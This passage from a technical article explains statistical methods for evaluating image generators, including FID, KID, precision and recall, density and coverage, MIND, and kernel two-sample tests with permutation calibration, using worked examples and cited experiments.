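# Two-Sample and Empirical-Likelihood Tests for Evaluating Generative Models

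## Comparing a model's samples with labelled real images

Two-sample tests and empirical-likelihood tests assess whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. For an image generator, researchers use them to test whether chance alone could explain the differences between its images and real photographs. An empirical-likelihood test also assigns each image a weight, which helps identify the images responsible for a mismatch. Published comparisons of generators more often report a single score, especially Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares summary statistics of the two sets but does not test whether chance could explain the difference.

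An image generator is a neural network that produces new images after training on a large set of existing ones. It defines a probability distribution *q* over images, producing some often, others rarely, and most possible arrangements of pixels never. Real images also follow a distribution, *p*, which nobody can write down. A perfect generator would have *q* = *p*, so evaluating a generator means finding out how far *q* is from *p* and in what way they differ.

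### Why the likelihood is out of reach

The likelihood of an image is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that a model gives it. For some generators, one can compare models by averaging the log-likelihoods of real images held out of training and preferring the model with the higher average. Autoregressive models produce an image one pixel at a time, so its likelihood is a product of pixel probabilities. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) lists several other families that have an exact or approximate likelihood.

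Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do not provide the probability of an image. A GAN turns a vector of random numbers, *z*, into an image in one pass, and is trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Calculating the probability of a given image would require adding up the probabilities of all the vectors that produce it, and the GAN has no formula for that sum. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) uses GANs as its example of models with an inaccessible likelihood.

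Diffusion models are a less clear-cut case. They start from pure noise and remove it over many steps, with a network that has learned to undo the gradual corruption of real images. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, set out two routes to a likelihood. The training objective gives a bound. A tighter figure comes from replacing the random denoising steps with a deterministic path from image to noise and adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the way:

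log *p*(z₀) = log *p*(z₁) + ∫ ∇·h(zₜ, t) dt

Here z₀ is the image (with a trace of noise), z₁ is the noise at the far end, h is the velocity along the path, and ∇·h is the rate of stretching. Computing ∇·h exactly takes a lot of compute in high dimensions, so practical implementations estimate it with random probes. The network and the numerical solution are also approximate. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) and *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) both list these errors. On images 32 pixels square, the calculation took Esfandiari and colleagues about 200 passes through the network for one well-known diffusion model.

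We could know a model's likelihood exactly and still not know what its images look like. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a generator that uses an excellent model 1% of the time and emits white noise the other 99%. This mixture gives any image at least one hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log 100, about 4.61. The log-likelihoods of competing models of 32-by-32 images can differ by thousands. The mixture therefore scores almost as well as the excellent model, even though 99% of its output is noise. A lookup table of stored training images has the opposite problem, because its images are convincing but its likelihood on new images is poor. Both examples are contrived, but Esfandiari and colleagues describe a milder conflict in ordinary diffusion models, where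 training that emphasises the noisiest steps tends to give realistic images and poor likelihoods.

Every generator can produce more images. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) starts from this fact in dealing with models that have no likelihood, since any method that compares a set of samples from the data with a set from the model can still be used.

### The two samples and their features

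The real images form the reference sample, and the generated images form the model sample. Most reference samples come from two public collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and deer, with 5,000 training images per class and a separate test set. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images, which are much larger, in 1,000 classes, including narrow ones such as "monarch butterfly" and "border collie". The class labels matter because many generators take a class as input and because researchers can use them to examine one class at a time.

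Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a third collection, ImageNetV2, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating ImageNet's original collection process. They gathered Flickr images uploaded in a similar period, paid online workers to check them, and kept 10,000. *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods* (Ravuri, Rey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced several of the tests that return a weight for each image, uses ImageNetV2 as a source of fixed comparison images rather than as a reference sample.

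Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly. When Theis and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 images by only two pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, the closest training image by pixel distance was the wrong one. So most methods first pass each image through a pretrained network and use the numbers from one of its inner layers as the image's features. The usual choice is the Pool3 layer of Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet images. This layer gives 2,048 numbers per image. BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent) and DINO are alternatives that learn without labels, roughly by training a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image.

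Ravuri and Vinyals call the choice of Inception features ad hoc, though they also cite evidence that such features agree with human judgements of similarity. Methods built on a network's features can't detect differences that the network discards, and a different network can give different results.

### Three questions, and four ways to fail

We can ask whether a model's images look good, whether they have the same distribution as real images, and, if not, where the distributions differ. People often treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) criticized the field for shifting, largely unnoticed, from learning a distribution to making attractive images.

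In the CIFAR-10 results of *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), people trying to tell real images from generated ones made errors on 39% of images for both BigGAN and StyleGAN2-ADA, where guessing would give about 50%. The two GANs had nearly equal precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space. They differed on recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, which was 0.44 for BigGAN and 0.51 for StyleGAN2-ADA. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) calls the two properties fidelity and diversity, and adds that the quality of a single generated image has no correct answer to check against.

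Ravuri and Vinyals addressed the second and third questions with a classifier. They replaced ImageNet's training images with images from a generator, trained a classifier on those alone, and tested it on real photographs. With real training images at 128 pixels square, the classifier's first guess was right 68.8% of the time. With images from BigGAN-deep, a larger GAN, the figure was 40.6%, although the GAN's FID of 4.22 was not far from the 1.61 of real images. A likelihood-based model with a much worse FID of 46.05 did better, at 54.1%. Accuracy broken down by class also identified particular classes that BigGAN-deep had failed to capture. Low accuracy is evidence that the distributions differ, but high accuracy doesn't establish that they match, because a generator that mixed real-looking images with noise unlike any of them could still train a good classifier.

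The real distribution is a weighted sum over classes, *p* = Σ w꜀ *p*꜀, where w꜀ is the share of class c and *p*꜀ is the distribution of images within it. A generator can get the shares wrong, the distributions within classes wrong, or both.

- **Mode dropping.** A mode is a distinct group within a distribution, such as a class, and a generator drops it when its share falls to zero. Ravuri and colleagues imitate this by treating CIFAR-10's own training images as the output of a pretend generator and deleting up to eight of the ten classes.
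- **Mode imbalance.** The group is present in the wrong proportion. In their version the first five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane to deer) make up one mode, the other five make up a second, and the first mode's share runs from 0 to 1.
- **Loss of variety within a class.** The shares are right, but *p*꜀ is too narrow. On ImageNet's monarch butterflies, Ravuri and colleagues found that BigGAN-deep was worst at swarms and at butterflies that fill much of the frame. A diffusion model they tried, the Cascaded Diffusion Model, also struggled with swarms. One could equally call the swarm a small mode that the generator dropped, and the line between the two failures depends on how finely one divides the data.
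- **Ignored labels.** The user asks for a butterfly and gets a dog. To simulate it, Ravuri and colleagues took real CIFAR-10 images and changed between 10% and 60% of the labels.

Unlike the other failures, the last one changes only the labels, so no comparison of images alone can detect it, however many images there are. Detecting it requires comparing images and labels jointly.

### Truncation and guidance

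Generators usually have a control that trades variety for better-looking individual images. For GANs, this control is truncation. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, describes training the generator on normally distributed random numbers, then redrawing any number whose magnitude exceeds a threshold when making images. Lowering the threshold improves individual images but makes the set less varied. FID improves at first as the threshold falls, then gets sharply worse.

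StyleGAN generators use a variant, which *TopP&R* (2023) spells out. The network first maps *z* to an intermediate vector w, and truncation pulls w toward its average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 truncation has no effect, and at ψ = 0 every image would be the same. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) measured the effect on a StyleGAN2-ADA model of human faces, using the generator's own untruncated output as the reference. As ψ decreased from 1 to 0.5, precision rose from 0.82 to 0.96 and recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22.

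Diffusion models have guidance. In the common version, classifier-free guidance, the model computes the direction in which to move a noisy image twice, once with the label c and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

v_γ(x | c) = v(x) + γ [v(x | c) − v(x)]

With γ = 1 the label has its ordinary effect, and with γ > 1 the sampler exaggerates that effect. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion models all adopted this form of guidance. Ravuri and colleagues study an older form, classifier guidance, which uses a separate image classifier to steer the sampler.

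*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines why guidance reduces variety by solving a simplified case exactly. In this case, the images for one label form several clusters, and the model without the label is a single Gaussian at the clusters' common centre, with the same spread as each cluster. Guidance moves each cluster γ times as far from that centre, which exaggerates its distinctive features, and concentrates probability around the single image the sampler reaches when its starting noise is exactly zero. This concentration has a limit, and the paper reports only a limited degree of it in large pretrained models.

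The measured losses in recall can still be severe. For DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model of ImageNet, Chen found an average recall of 0.75 at a guidance strength of 1, with precision between 0.4 and 0.65. At strength 8, precision could be as high as 0.89, but recall fell to 0.025. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) also reports that recall falls for Stable Diffusion v1.4 as guidance strength rises from 3.5 to 7.5.

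Both controls change one number without altering the trained network, so a researcher can use them to check an evaluation method by reducing the samples' variety in steps and seeing whether the method's results change.

### Is the gap more than chance?

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the model sample and the reference sample come from the same distribution, and computes a statistic that tends to be large when they don't. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a level fixed in advance, often 0.05, which is the rate of false alarms the researcher accepts. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions differ, and it depends on the kind of difference, its size and the number of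 images.

In Chen's CIFAR-10 experiments, each of 500 runs compared two separate sets of 200 real images at level 0.05. The test rejected in 4.8% of the runs, close to the expected 5%. When the second set lacked two of the ten classes, the test rejected in 85% of 300 runs. It missed the difference in the other 15%, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that two distributions are equal.

Scores reported without a test also need a real-against-real baseline, because two sets of real images differ by chance. A perfect match would have an FID of 0, but Chen's real-against-real FID was 121.0 with 200 images in each set, about 24 with 2,000, and about 2 with 25,000. In the 200-image comparison, a diffusion model scored 130.8, which is far from 0 but fairly close to the real-image baseline. Chen's test still separated the two cases, giving a p-value of 0.002 for the diffusion model, the smallest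 possible with 499 random reshufflings, and 0.878 for the real images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) warns that this dependence on sample size can affect comparisons between models even at practical scales.

Empirical-likelihood scores need a baseline too. Ravuri and colleagues report theirs on a scale where 1.0 is ideal, but when they scored real training images instead of generated ones, one of their tests gave 1.138 on ImageNet and 1.198 on CIFAR-10. A generator that scored 1.2 on CIFAR-10 would therefore be doing about as well as real images on this test.

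The baseline should come from a random split of a single collection, because two sets of real photographs gathered by different teams can differ by much more than chance. Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could when they built ImageNetV2, but image classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, compared with a sampling error of about one point for 10,000 images. They attribute most of the drop to small differences in how people selected the images, which made the new ones slightly harder. A sensitive enough test would correctly reject the hypothesis that two such sets come from the same distribution.

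## Sample-based scores and the differences they miss

Commonly used scores condense the model sample, and usually the reference sample too, into a few numbers. If two distributions differ only in ways that leave those numbers unchanged, the score can't detect the difference, however many images the researcher collects.

### Inception Score

The Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses only the generated images. For each generated image x, the Inception network outputs probabilities p(y | x) for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Averaging these over all the generated images gives p(y), the mix of classes in the whole sample. The score is

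IS = exp( E_x [ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is high when the network is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. According to *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018), Salimans and colleagues designed it to reward those two qualities.

The score ranges from 1 to 1,000. A generator that produced only one convincing picture of each of the 1,000 classes, all equally often, would reach the maximum, so the score doesn't measure variety within a class. It doesn't measure resemblance to the reference sample either, because, as *A Novel Measure to Evaluate Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) points out, the formula doesn't use real images.

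### FID and KID

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID as a more consistent alternative to the Inception Score. To compute it, one takes the features of the real images and the features of the generated images, and finds the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set. Then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2} )

where r stands for real, g for generated, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIND* that this is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. In other words, it is the smallest average squared distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one Gaussian into the other. With a single feature the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. With Inception's 2,048 features,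 FID keeps 2,048 means and about 2.1 million variances and covariances from each sample, and discards everything else.

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) in *Demystifying MMD GANs*. It is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between the two samples. The measure of similarity, or kernel, is

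k(x, y) = (x·y / d + 1)³

where d is the number of features. The score adds the average similarity between pairs of generated images to the average between pairs of real images, then subtracts twice the average between a generated and a real image. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which repeats the calculation on many random subsets and averages the results. Because the estimate leaves out each image's similarity to itself, it is unbiased, and it can come out slightly negative when the distributions match.

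The cube in the kernel determines what KID keeps. With one feature, (xy + 1)³ = 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³. Substituting this into the sum of averages gives, with unlimited data,

KID = 3(Δm₁)² + 3(Δm₂)² + (Δm₃)²

where Δm₁ is the difference between the two samples' average values, Δm₂ the difference between their average squares, and Δm₃ the difference between their average cubes. With many features, the same holds for averages of products of up to three features. So KID uses one more order of moments than FID.

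### A coin and a normal distribution

Suppose the real data have one feature, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the generator outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two distributions are easy to tell apart because the real data spread over the whole line, while the generator produces only two values.

A standard normal distribution and a fair coin with values −1 and 1 both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID between them is 0. Their third moments are also both 0, and KID's degree-three kernel compares only the first three moments, so KID is 0 too. Their fourth moments differ, at 3 for the normal distribution and 1 for the coin. A degree-four kernel would detect that difference, but a polynomial kernel of any degree misses differences that appear only in higher moments. With some other kernels, such as the Gaussian, the distance between two distributions is 0 only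 if they are identical.

Chen states a general result that covers FID. If a score depends only on means and covariances and equals zero when they agree, then for every distribution P with finite variances, not all zero, some different distribution Q scores exactly zero against P.

The proof has two cases. If P is not Gaussian, let Q be the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. If P is Gaussian, it can be built by scaling and rotating independent standard normal variables and then adding the mean. In that case, let Q be the distribution built the same way from independent variables that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Q has the same mean and covariance as P, but it can take only finitely many values, so it isn't Gaussian.

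### Noise that scores better than photographs

Chen showed that the same thing can happen with actual pixels. He started from 512 images of 64×64 random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the images' Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of an ImageNet reference sample. The results still looked like noise. Their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out real ImageNet images scored 58.6. On CIFAR-10 the noise scored 31.1 and real images 76.0. KID didn't separate the ImageNet noise from real images either, with estimates within 0.0001 of zero for both.

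In a second experiment, Chen directly built 2,500 feature vectors in two clusters and adjusted them to have exactly the mean and covariance of the real CIFAR-10 reference features. Their FID was 0.003, compared with 19.5 for a separate set of real features.

These sets scored better than real images because Chen fitted them to the same sample he used to score them, so they mostly lack the chance differences that held-out photographs have. A generator without access to the reference sample's exact moments would not get this advantage. To imitate that case, Chen also drew fresh samples from a two-cluster distribution whose moments matched those of the real features. Their FID was within about 0.2 of the real-image baseline with 2,000 images per set, and within about 0.01 with 25,000. The wrong distribution no longer scored better than the real one, but FID did not distinguish them at either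 size. Chen's ZID test, which combines several measures of similarity within each sample, rejected equality in all 20 repetitions with 2,000 images per set.

In a related attack, Berthet and colleagues started with 4,096 copies of one normal-looking picture and altered each copy by an amount too small to see, so that the features of the whole set would match a target mean and covariance. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, although the copies still looked identical to a viewer.

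### The effect of sample size on FID

FID is biased upward in finite samples, which is why two sets of real images never score 0. For a feature with variance σ², the means of two independent samples of n images have an average squared difference of 2σ²/n, even though the true means are equal. FID adds these squared differences over 2,048 features, and they can't cancel because none are negative. The covariances cause a larger problem. With 2,048 images or fewer, the estimated covariance matrix is rank-deficient, meaning it has zero variance in some directions where real images do vary. Berthet and colleagues give this as the reason researchers usually compute FID from 10,000 or 50,000 images.

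The bias can reverse a ranking. In one of Chen's experiments, a sample of 2,500 real feature vectors got an average FID of 19.50. When he made the sample worse by pulling every vector 10% of the way toward the mean, which reduces variety, FID fell slightly to 19.43. Pulling the vectors inward probably reduces sampling noise by more than it increases the real distance. Chen also compared pairs of samples, one mildly collapsed and the other severely, using 200 images per set and 128 features. FID gave the severe collapse the worse score in only 27 of 100 pairs, where guessing would get about 50. KID, which doesn't have the bias, was right in only 64.

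Chen mentions a correction called FID∞, which extrapolates from smaller samples to estimate the score for infinitely many images. It reduces the bias but uses only means and covariances, so the coin would still get a perfect score.

### Precision and recall

FID and KID each return one number, which doesn't distinguish bad images from missing variety. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* with four versions of the face generator StyleGAN. Two had almost the same FID, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made varied faces, nearly all of low quality. The version with the best FID visibly distorted some faces.

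Their alternative estimates the region of feature space that each sample occupies. Around each real image, draw a ball whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images. The balls together approximate the region where real images lie. Do the same for the generated images. Then

precision = share of generated images that lie in at least one real ball

recall = share of real images that lie in at least one generated ball

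For the coin and the normal distribution, precision would be close to 1 because +1 and −1 are ordinary values for a normal variable. Recall would be 0 because the generator repeats the same two values, so its balls have radius zero and contain no real point.

Precision and recall don't measure how much probability lies in each region, so recall can detect a dropped mode but miss a severe imbalance between modes. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* with a mixture of ten clusters in 64 dimensions. They gradually reduced the shares of nine clusters in the generated sample. Recall hardly moved until the tenth cluster held 90% of the sample, since a few points in each of the other nine were enough to keep those regions covered. The same happened with images of handwritten digits when they increased the share of zeros.

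Sykes and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the real distribution is white noise and the generator produces a picture of a dog with a little noise added. White noise could in principle produce any image, so the generator's true precision is 1, even though in practice no sample of white noise would look like a dog. They recommend a full precision-recall curve because it also reflects how the two distributions allocate their probability.

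The estimates also depend heavily on k, because a larger k makes every ball bigger, which raises both precision and recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 with 50,000 images because in their tests this usually kept both numbers away from 0 and 1. Naeem and colleagues object that nobody knows the principle behind this choice. *PrITTI* (2025), a paper on generating 3D city scenes, reports that both numbers rose when k went from 3 to 5, that precision fell as the number of images grew, and that implementation details also mattered. Sykes and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two Gaussians whose centres differed slightly. With k = 4, the estimates were too low and changed a lot depending on whether the points used to draw the balls were also used for scoring. With k = 100, the square root of the sample size, reusing the points made only a marginal difference.

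Even a perfect generator can have low precision and recall. Naeem and colleagues drew both the real and generated samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian and found a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. A reader who expected a perfect generator to score 1 would wrongly conclude that about a third of the generated samples were unrealistic.

### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed a replacement pair of scores that use only the balls around real images. They avoided balls around generated images because a generator's strangest images are far from all the others, so their balls are very large and inflate recall.

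density = (1 / kM) × the number of real balls containing each generated image, added up over all M generated images

coverage = share of real balls that contain at least one generated image

These definitions have the advantage that one can calculate the scores a perfect generator should get. Its expected density is exactly 1. For coverage, suppose the real and generated samples are large, equal in size and drawn from the same distribution. Each of a real image's nearest neighbours is then equally likely to be real or generated. The image's ball contains no generated image only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, which has a probability of about 1/2ᵏ. Expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, whatever the distribution and the number of features. Naeem and colleagues used this to choose k = 5 and 10,000 images, which gives 0.969. On their identical Gaussians, measured density was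 1.06 and coverage 0.97. Coverage also fell steadily in the experiment with nine shrinking clusters.

Density has no upper limit, so a generator that concentrates on the most typical images can score higher than one that matches the real distribution exactly. In Chen's truncation experiment with a face generator, density rose from 0.96 to 1.94 as the images became less varied. Coverage counts a real image as covered whether its ball contains one generated image or a thousand, so it also discards information about proportions, though less than recall does.

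### Twelve scores and thirty criteria

Several groups have since proposed further pairs. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) compared six pairs, twelve scores in all, and argued that every one of them is flawed. They collected failures reported in earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned each into a simple experiment with artificial data and an exact rule for passing. A typical experiment moves one Gaussian away from another and checks that the score falls and reaches 0 when the two no longer overlap. Fifteen experiments gave thirty pass-or-fail results for each score.

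Density did best, with 18 passes out of 30. Coverage had 13, precision 11 and recall 9, and none of the other eight scores passed more than 13. Leaving out the four results that concern problems specific to tables of numbers changes little, since density would still pass 16 of 26.

All twelve scores fell correctly when one Gaussian moved away from the other, but they all failed when the real and generated data were identical in many dimensions and very different in one. Ten of the twelve use Euclidean distance between points, so random differences in the other dimensions hide a large difference in one. None of the scores stabilized as soon as the samples passed 1,000 points, and some were still changing at around 10,000. All six recall-type scores also failed when the real data had two clusters and the generator produced one wide cloud over both.

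Räisä and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use any of these scores to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another model. They answer the objection that artificial data are too simple to reveal much about real images by arguing that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. This seems right for failures caused by high-dimensional distance, since image features have many more dimensions than the data in most of the experiments. Success on simple data is weaker evidence of how a score will perform on real images.

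### Wrong labels

Every score in this section takes only images as input, so none of them can detect when a generator ignores the requested class. To compute FID on CIFAR-10, for example, a researcher requests equal numbers of images from each class and pools the results. A generator that made perfect images but swapped cats and dogs would produce the same pool as one that followed the labels. The Inception Score does use classes, but they are the ones the Inception network predicts, not the ones requested.

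Computing a separate score for each class would catch the swap. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this for some ImageNet classes with BigGAN, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features, so each class's covariance matrix is rank-deficient. Low per-class scores can also mislead. BigGAN had very low recall on lemons and broccoli but quite good FID, because lemons don't vary much and missing most of that variation adds little to the FID.

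### Why researchers still use the scores

FID needs no training and no human raters. Once the network has computed the features, one formula gives the score from the mean and covariance matrix of each sample. Laboratories that use the same network, reference sample and number of images can compare their scores directly, as researchers have done since 2017.

FID detects many ordinary defects. When Chen made samples worse by shifting their features, changing how features varied together, or adding images unlike any real one, FID ranked the worse sample below the better one in at least 98 of 100 pairs, and KID did so in all of them. With a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, FID moved steadily toward the real-image baseline as the number of denoising steps rose from 5 to 25. Chen also used FID as the statistic in a test on 200 images per set, which detected two missing CIFAR-10 classes in 93% of runs,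 more often than his own test did.

FID can fairly be defended for comparing very different models, because most flaws in a generator will change some mean or covariance, and sets of images with matched moments are rare unless someone builds them on purpose. This defence gets weaker as models improve and as researchers select for FID itself. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that FID gave better scores to StyleGAN variants with high recall than to those with high precision, a ranking that may not suit the intended use.

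FID and KID are also symmetric, so swapping the two samples doesn't change them. In Chen's experiments with DiT-XL/2, both scores were lowest at a guidance strength of 2 and higher at 1 and 8. The images were too scattered at strength 1 and had too little variety at strength 8, but neither score distinguishes these two problems.

### Repairs

Some repairs change the features. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking FID* that Inception features represent the varied output of modern text-to-image models poorly, and they recommend an MMD on features from another network. For data unlike ImageNet, Naeem and colleagues suggest a network with random, untrained weights. On spectrograms of spoken digits, recall was 0.029 with trained features and 0.572 with random ones, which better matched the variety of the recordings. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion adjust the distances instead.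 In high dimensions, a few points tend to become the nearest neighbours of many others. This effect, called hubness, distorts any score that relies on neighbours. Their method, *GICDM*, corrects the neighbourhoods of both real and generated images.

The Monge Inception Distance (MIND), which Berthet and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replaces FID's formula and can use any features. It projects every image's features onto a random direction, which gives one number per image. It then sorts the real and generated numbers separately, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences. MIND repeats this for 100 to 1,000 directions, averages the results, and multiplies by 3d, where d is the number of feature dimensions, to put the score on roughly the same scale as FID. When MIND compares the coin with the normal distribution, d is 1, and sorting pairs every negative normal value with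 −1 and every positive one with +1. The average squared difference is 2 − 2√(2/π), about 0.40, so MIND is about 1.2, while FID and KID are 0.

With unlimited images and directions, MIND is zero only if the two feature distributions are equal. In tests on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, it reliably separated generated images from real ones with 5,000 images per set, while FID needed more than 10,000. Computing it from 5,000 images took less than a hundredth of the time FID takes. The changelog for the next release of torch-fidelity, a software library for scoring generators, lists MIND as an addition.

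MIND is harder to fool than FID, but it can still be fooled. After the attack with 4,096 copies of one picture, MIND fell to 31.1% of its starting value, while FID fell to 11.2%. MIND is also less sensitive in high dimensions than the one-feature example suggests. If the real data had 2,048 independent normal variables and a generator produced 2,048 independent coin flips instead, the two samples would look nearly the same along almost every direction. A random direction gives a weighted sum of all the coin flips, and that sum is very close to normal.

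## Two-sample tests based on kernels, counts and classifiers

KID misses the difference between the coin and the normal distribution because its kernel is cubic, but other kernels can detect it. A researcher still needs a rule for deciding when a distance is too large to attribute to chance.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

For any kernel k, the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the real and generated distributions is

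MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent real images, y and y′ are independent generated images, and E is the average over all such pairs. If the two distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and MMD is 0. As with KID, the estimate leaves out each image's similarity to itself.

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). It gives 1 for identical images and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. For the coin and the normal distribution with σ = 1, the three averages are:

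- Two normal draws have an average similarity of 1/√3, or 0.577.
- Two coin flips agree half the time, with similarity 1, and differ by 2 the other half, with similarity e⁻², or 0.135. The average is 0.568.
- A coin flip and a normal draw have an average similarity of e^(−1/4)/√2, or 0.551.

So MMD² = 0.577 + 0.568 − 2(0.551), which is about 0.044 before rounding the terms. FID and KID were both 0.

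Characteristic functions explain why the Gaussian kernel succeeds. The characteristic function of a distribution is φ(ω) = E exp(iω·x), the average value of a wave with frequency ω. Two distributions are equal exactly when their characteristic functions agree at every frequency. For a kernel that depends only on x − y,

MMD² = ∫ |φ_p(ω) − φ_q(ω)|² Λ(ω) dω

where the weights Λ come from the kernel's Fourier transform. The Gaussian kernel gives every frequency a positive weight, so any difference between the distributions adds something to the integral. The normal distribution has φ(ω) = exp(−ω²/2) and the coin has φ(ω) = cos ω. At ω = π, for example, these are 0.007 and −1. Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if its MMD is zero only for equal distributions, which rules out polynomial kernels such as KID's.

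This guarantee concerns the exact distributions, and a small sample may not reveal a difference that exists. With σ = 10 instead of 1, the MMD² between the coin and the normal distribution is still positive but below 10⁻⁸, because all the points count as nearly identical under such a wide kernel. With a very narrow kernel, hardly any two images from a continuous distribution are close enough to count as similar. Many researchers set σ to the median distance between images in the pooled sample, which is convenient but may be far from the best choice for detecting a particular difference.

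### Permutation calibration

How large an estimated MMD gets by chance depends on the unknown distribution of the images, so no single table of thresholds works for all data. Permutation calibration finds the threshold from the images being tested. If the real and generated images have the same distribution, shuffling the labels "real" and "generated" should not systematically change the estimated MMD.

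1. Compute the statistic T on the two samples as they are.
2. Pool all the images and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic again on the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled statistics at least as large as T) / (B + 1).
6. Reject equality if p is at or below the chosen level, such as 0.05.

Suppose three real images have values 1, 2 and 5 on a single feature, and three generated images have values 4, 6 and 7. Let the statistic be the absolute difference between the two averages, which is 3. Of the 20 ways to choose which three images to call real, four give a difference of at least 3: the actual choice {1, 2, 5}, the choice {1, 2, 4}, and the same two splits with the labels swapped. The p-value is therefore 4/20, or 0.2. Even the most extreme split would give 2/20, or 0.1, so this test could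 never reject at level 0.05 with three images in each group.

Two samples of 200 images have about 10¹¹⁹ possible labellings, so a permutation test draws some at random. If 3 of 99 shuffled statistics reach the observed one, p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04 and the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. If none do, p is 0.01 rather than 0, because the 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the actual labelling as one more arrangement. Under the null hypothesis, all 100 arrangements are equally likely to have the largest statistic, so the actual one ranks in the top five at most 5% of the time. This argument works for any statistic and any sample size, so FID can also be used as a test statistic.

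A permutation test requires exchangeable labels, meaning that under the null hypothesis every relabelling is as likely as the actual one. *Beyond χ²* (Bayer and Spergel, 2026), a study of such tests for astronomy and biology, explains how this can fail. Observations that depend on one another, such as cells from the same culture, have to move between groups together. If a preparation step uses the labels, the researcher must repeat it after each shuffle. Normalizing the two samples separately can also erase the difference one wants to detect. Exchangeability also fails for the noise images that Chen fitted to the reference sample, so he treats their permutation p-value as descriptive.

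Bayer and Spergel checked the false-alarm rate of five tests in 1,000 experiments, each with two samples of 100 measurements from the same distribution. At a nominal 5%, the rates ran from 4.6% to 6.1%, within the range expected by chance. MMD also took little compute to calibrate, because shuffling labels doesn't change the similarity between any two measurements. A version with five bandwidths took 0.013 seconds, including 500 shuffles.

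### Average similarity at witness points

The mean embedding of a distribution p is the average similarity of its images to a fixed point t, μ_p(t) = E k(x, t). MMD measures the overall size of the difference between two mean embeddings, but one can instead compare them at a few chosen points. With the Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the average similarity to the point t = 0 is 0.707 for the normal distribution and 0.607 for the coin. At t = 2, it is 0.260 for the normal distribution and 0.309 for the coin, so the order reverses.

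Chwialkowski and colleagues introduced a test that uses these averages in 2015. Choose J points, t₁ to t_J, which are witness points. Replace each image x by the vector z(x) = (k(x, t₁), …, k(x, t_J)), and compare the average vectors of the two samples with Hotelling's statistic

T² = (mn / (m + n)) (z̄_r − z̄_g)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z̄_r − z̄_g)

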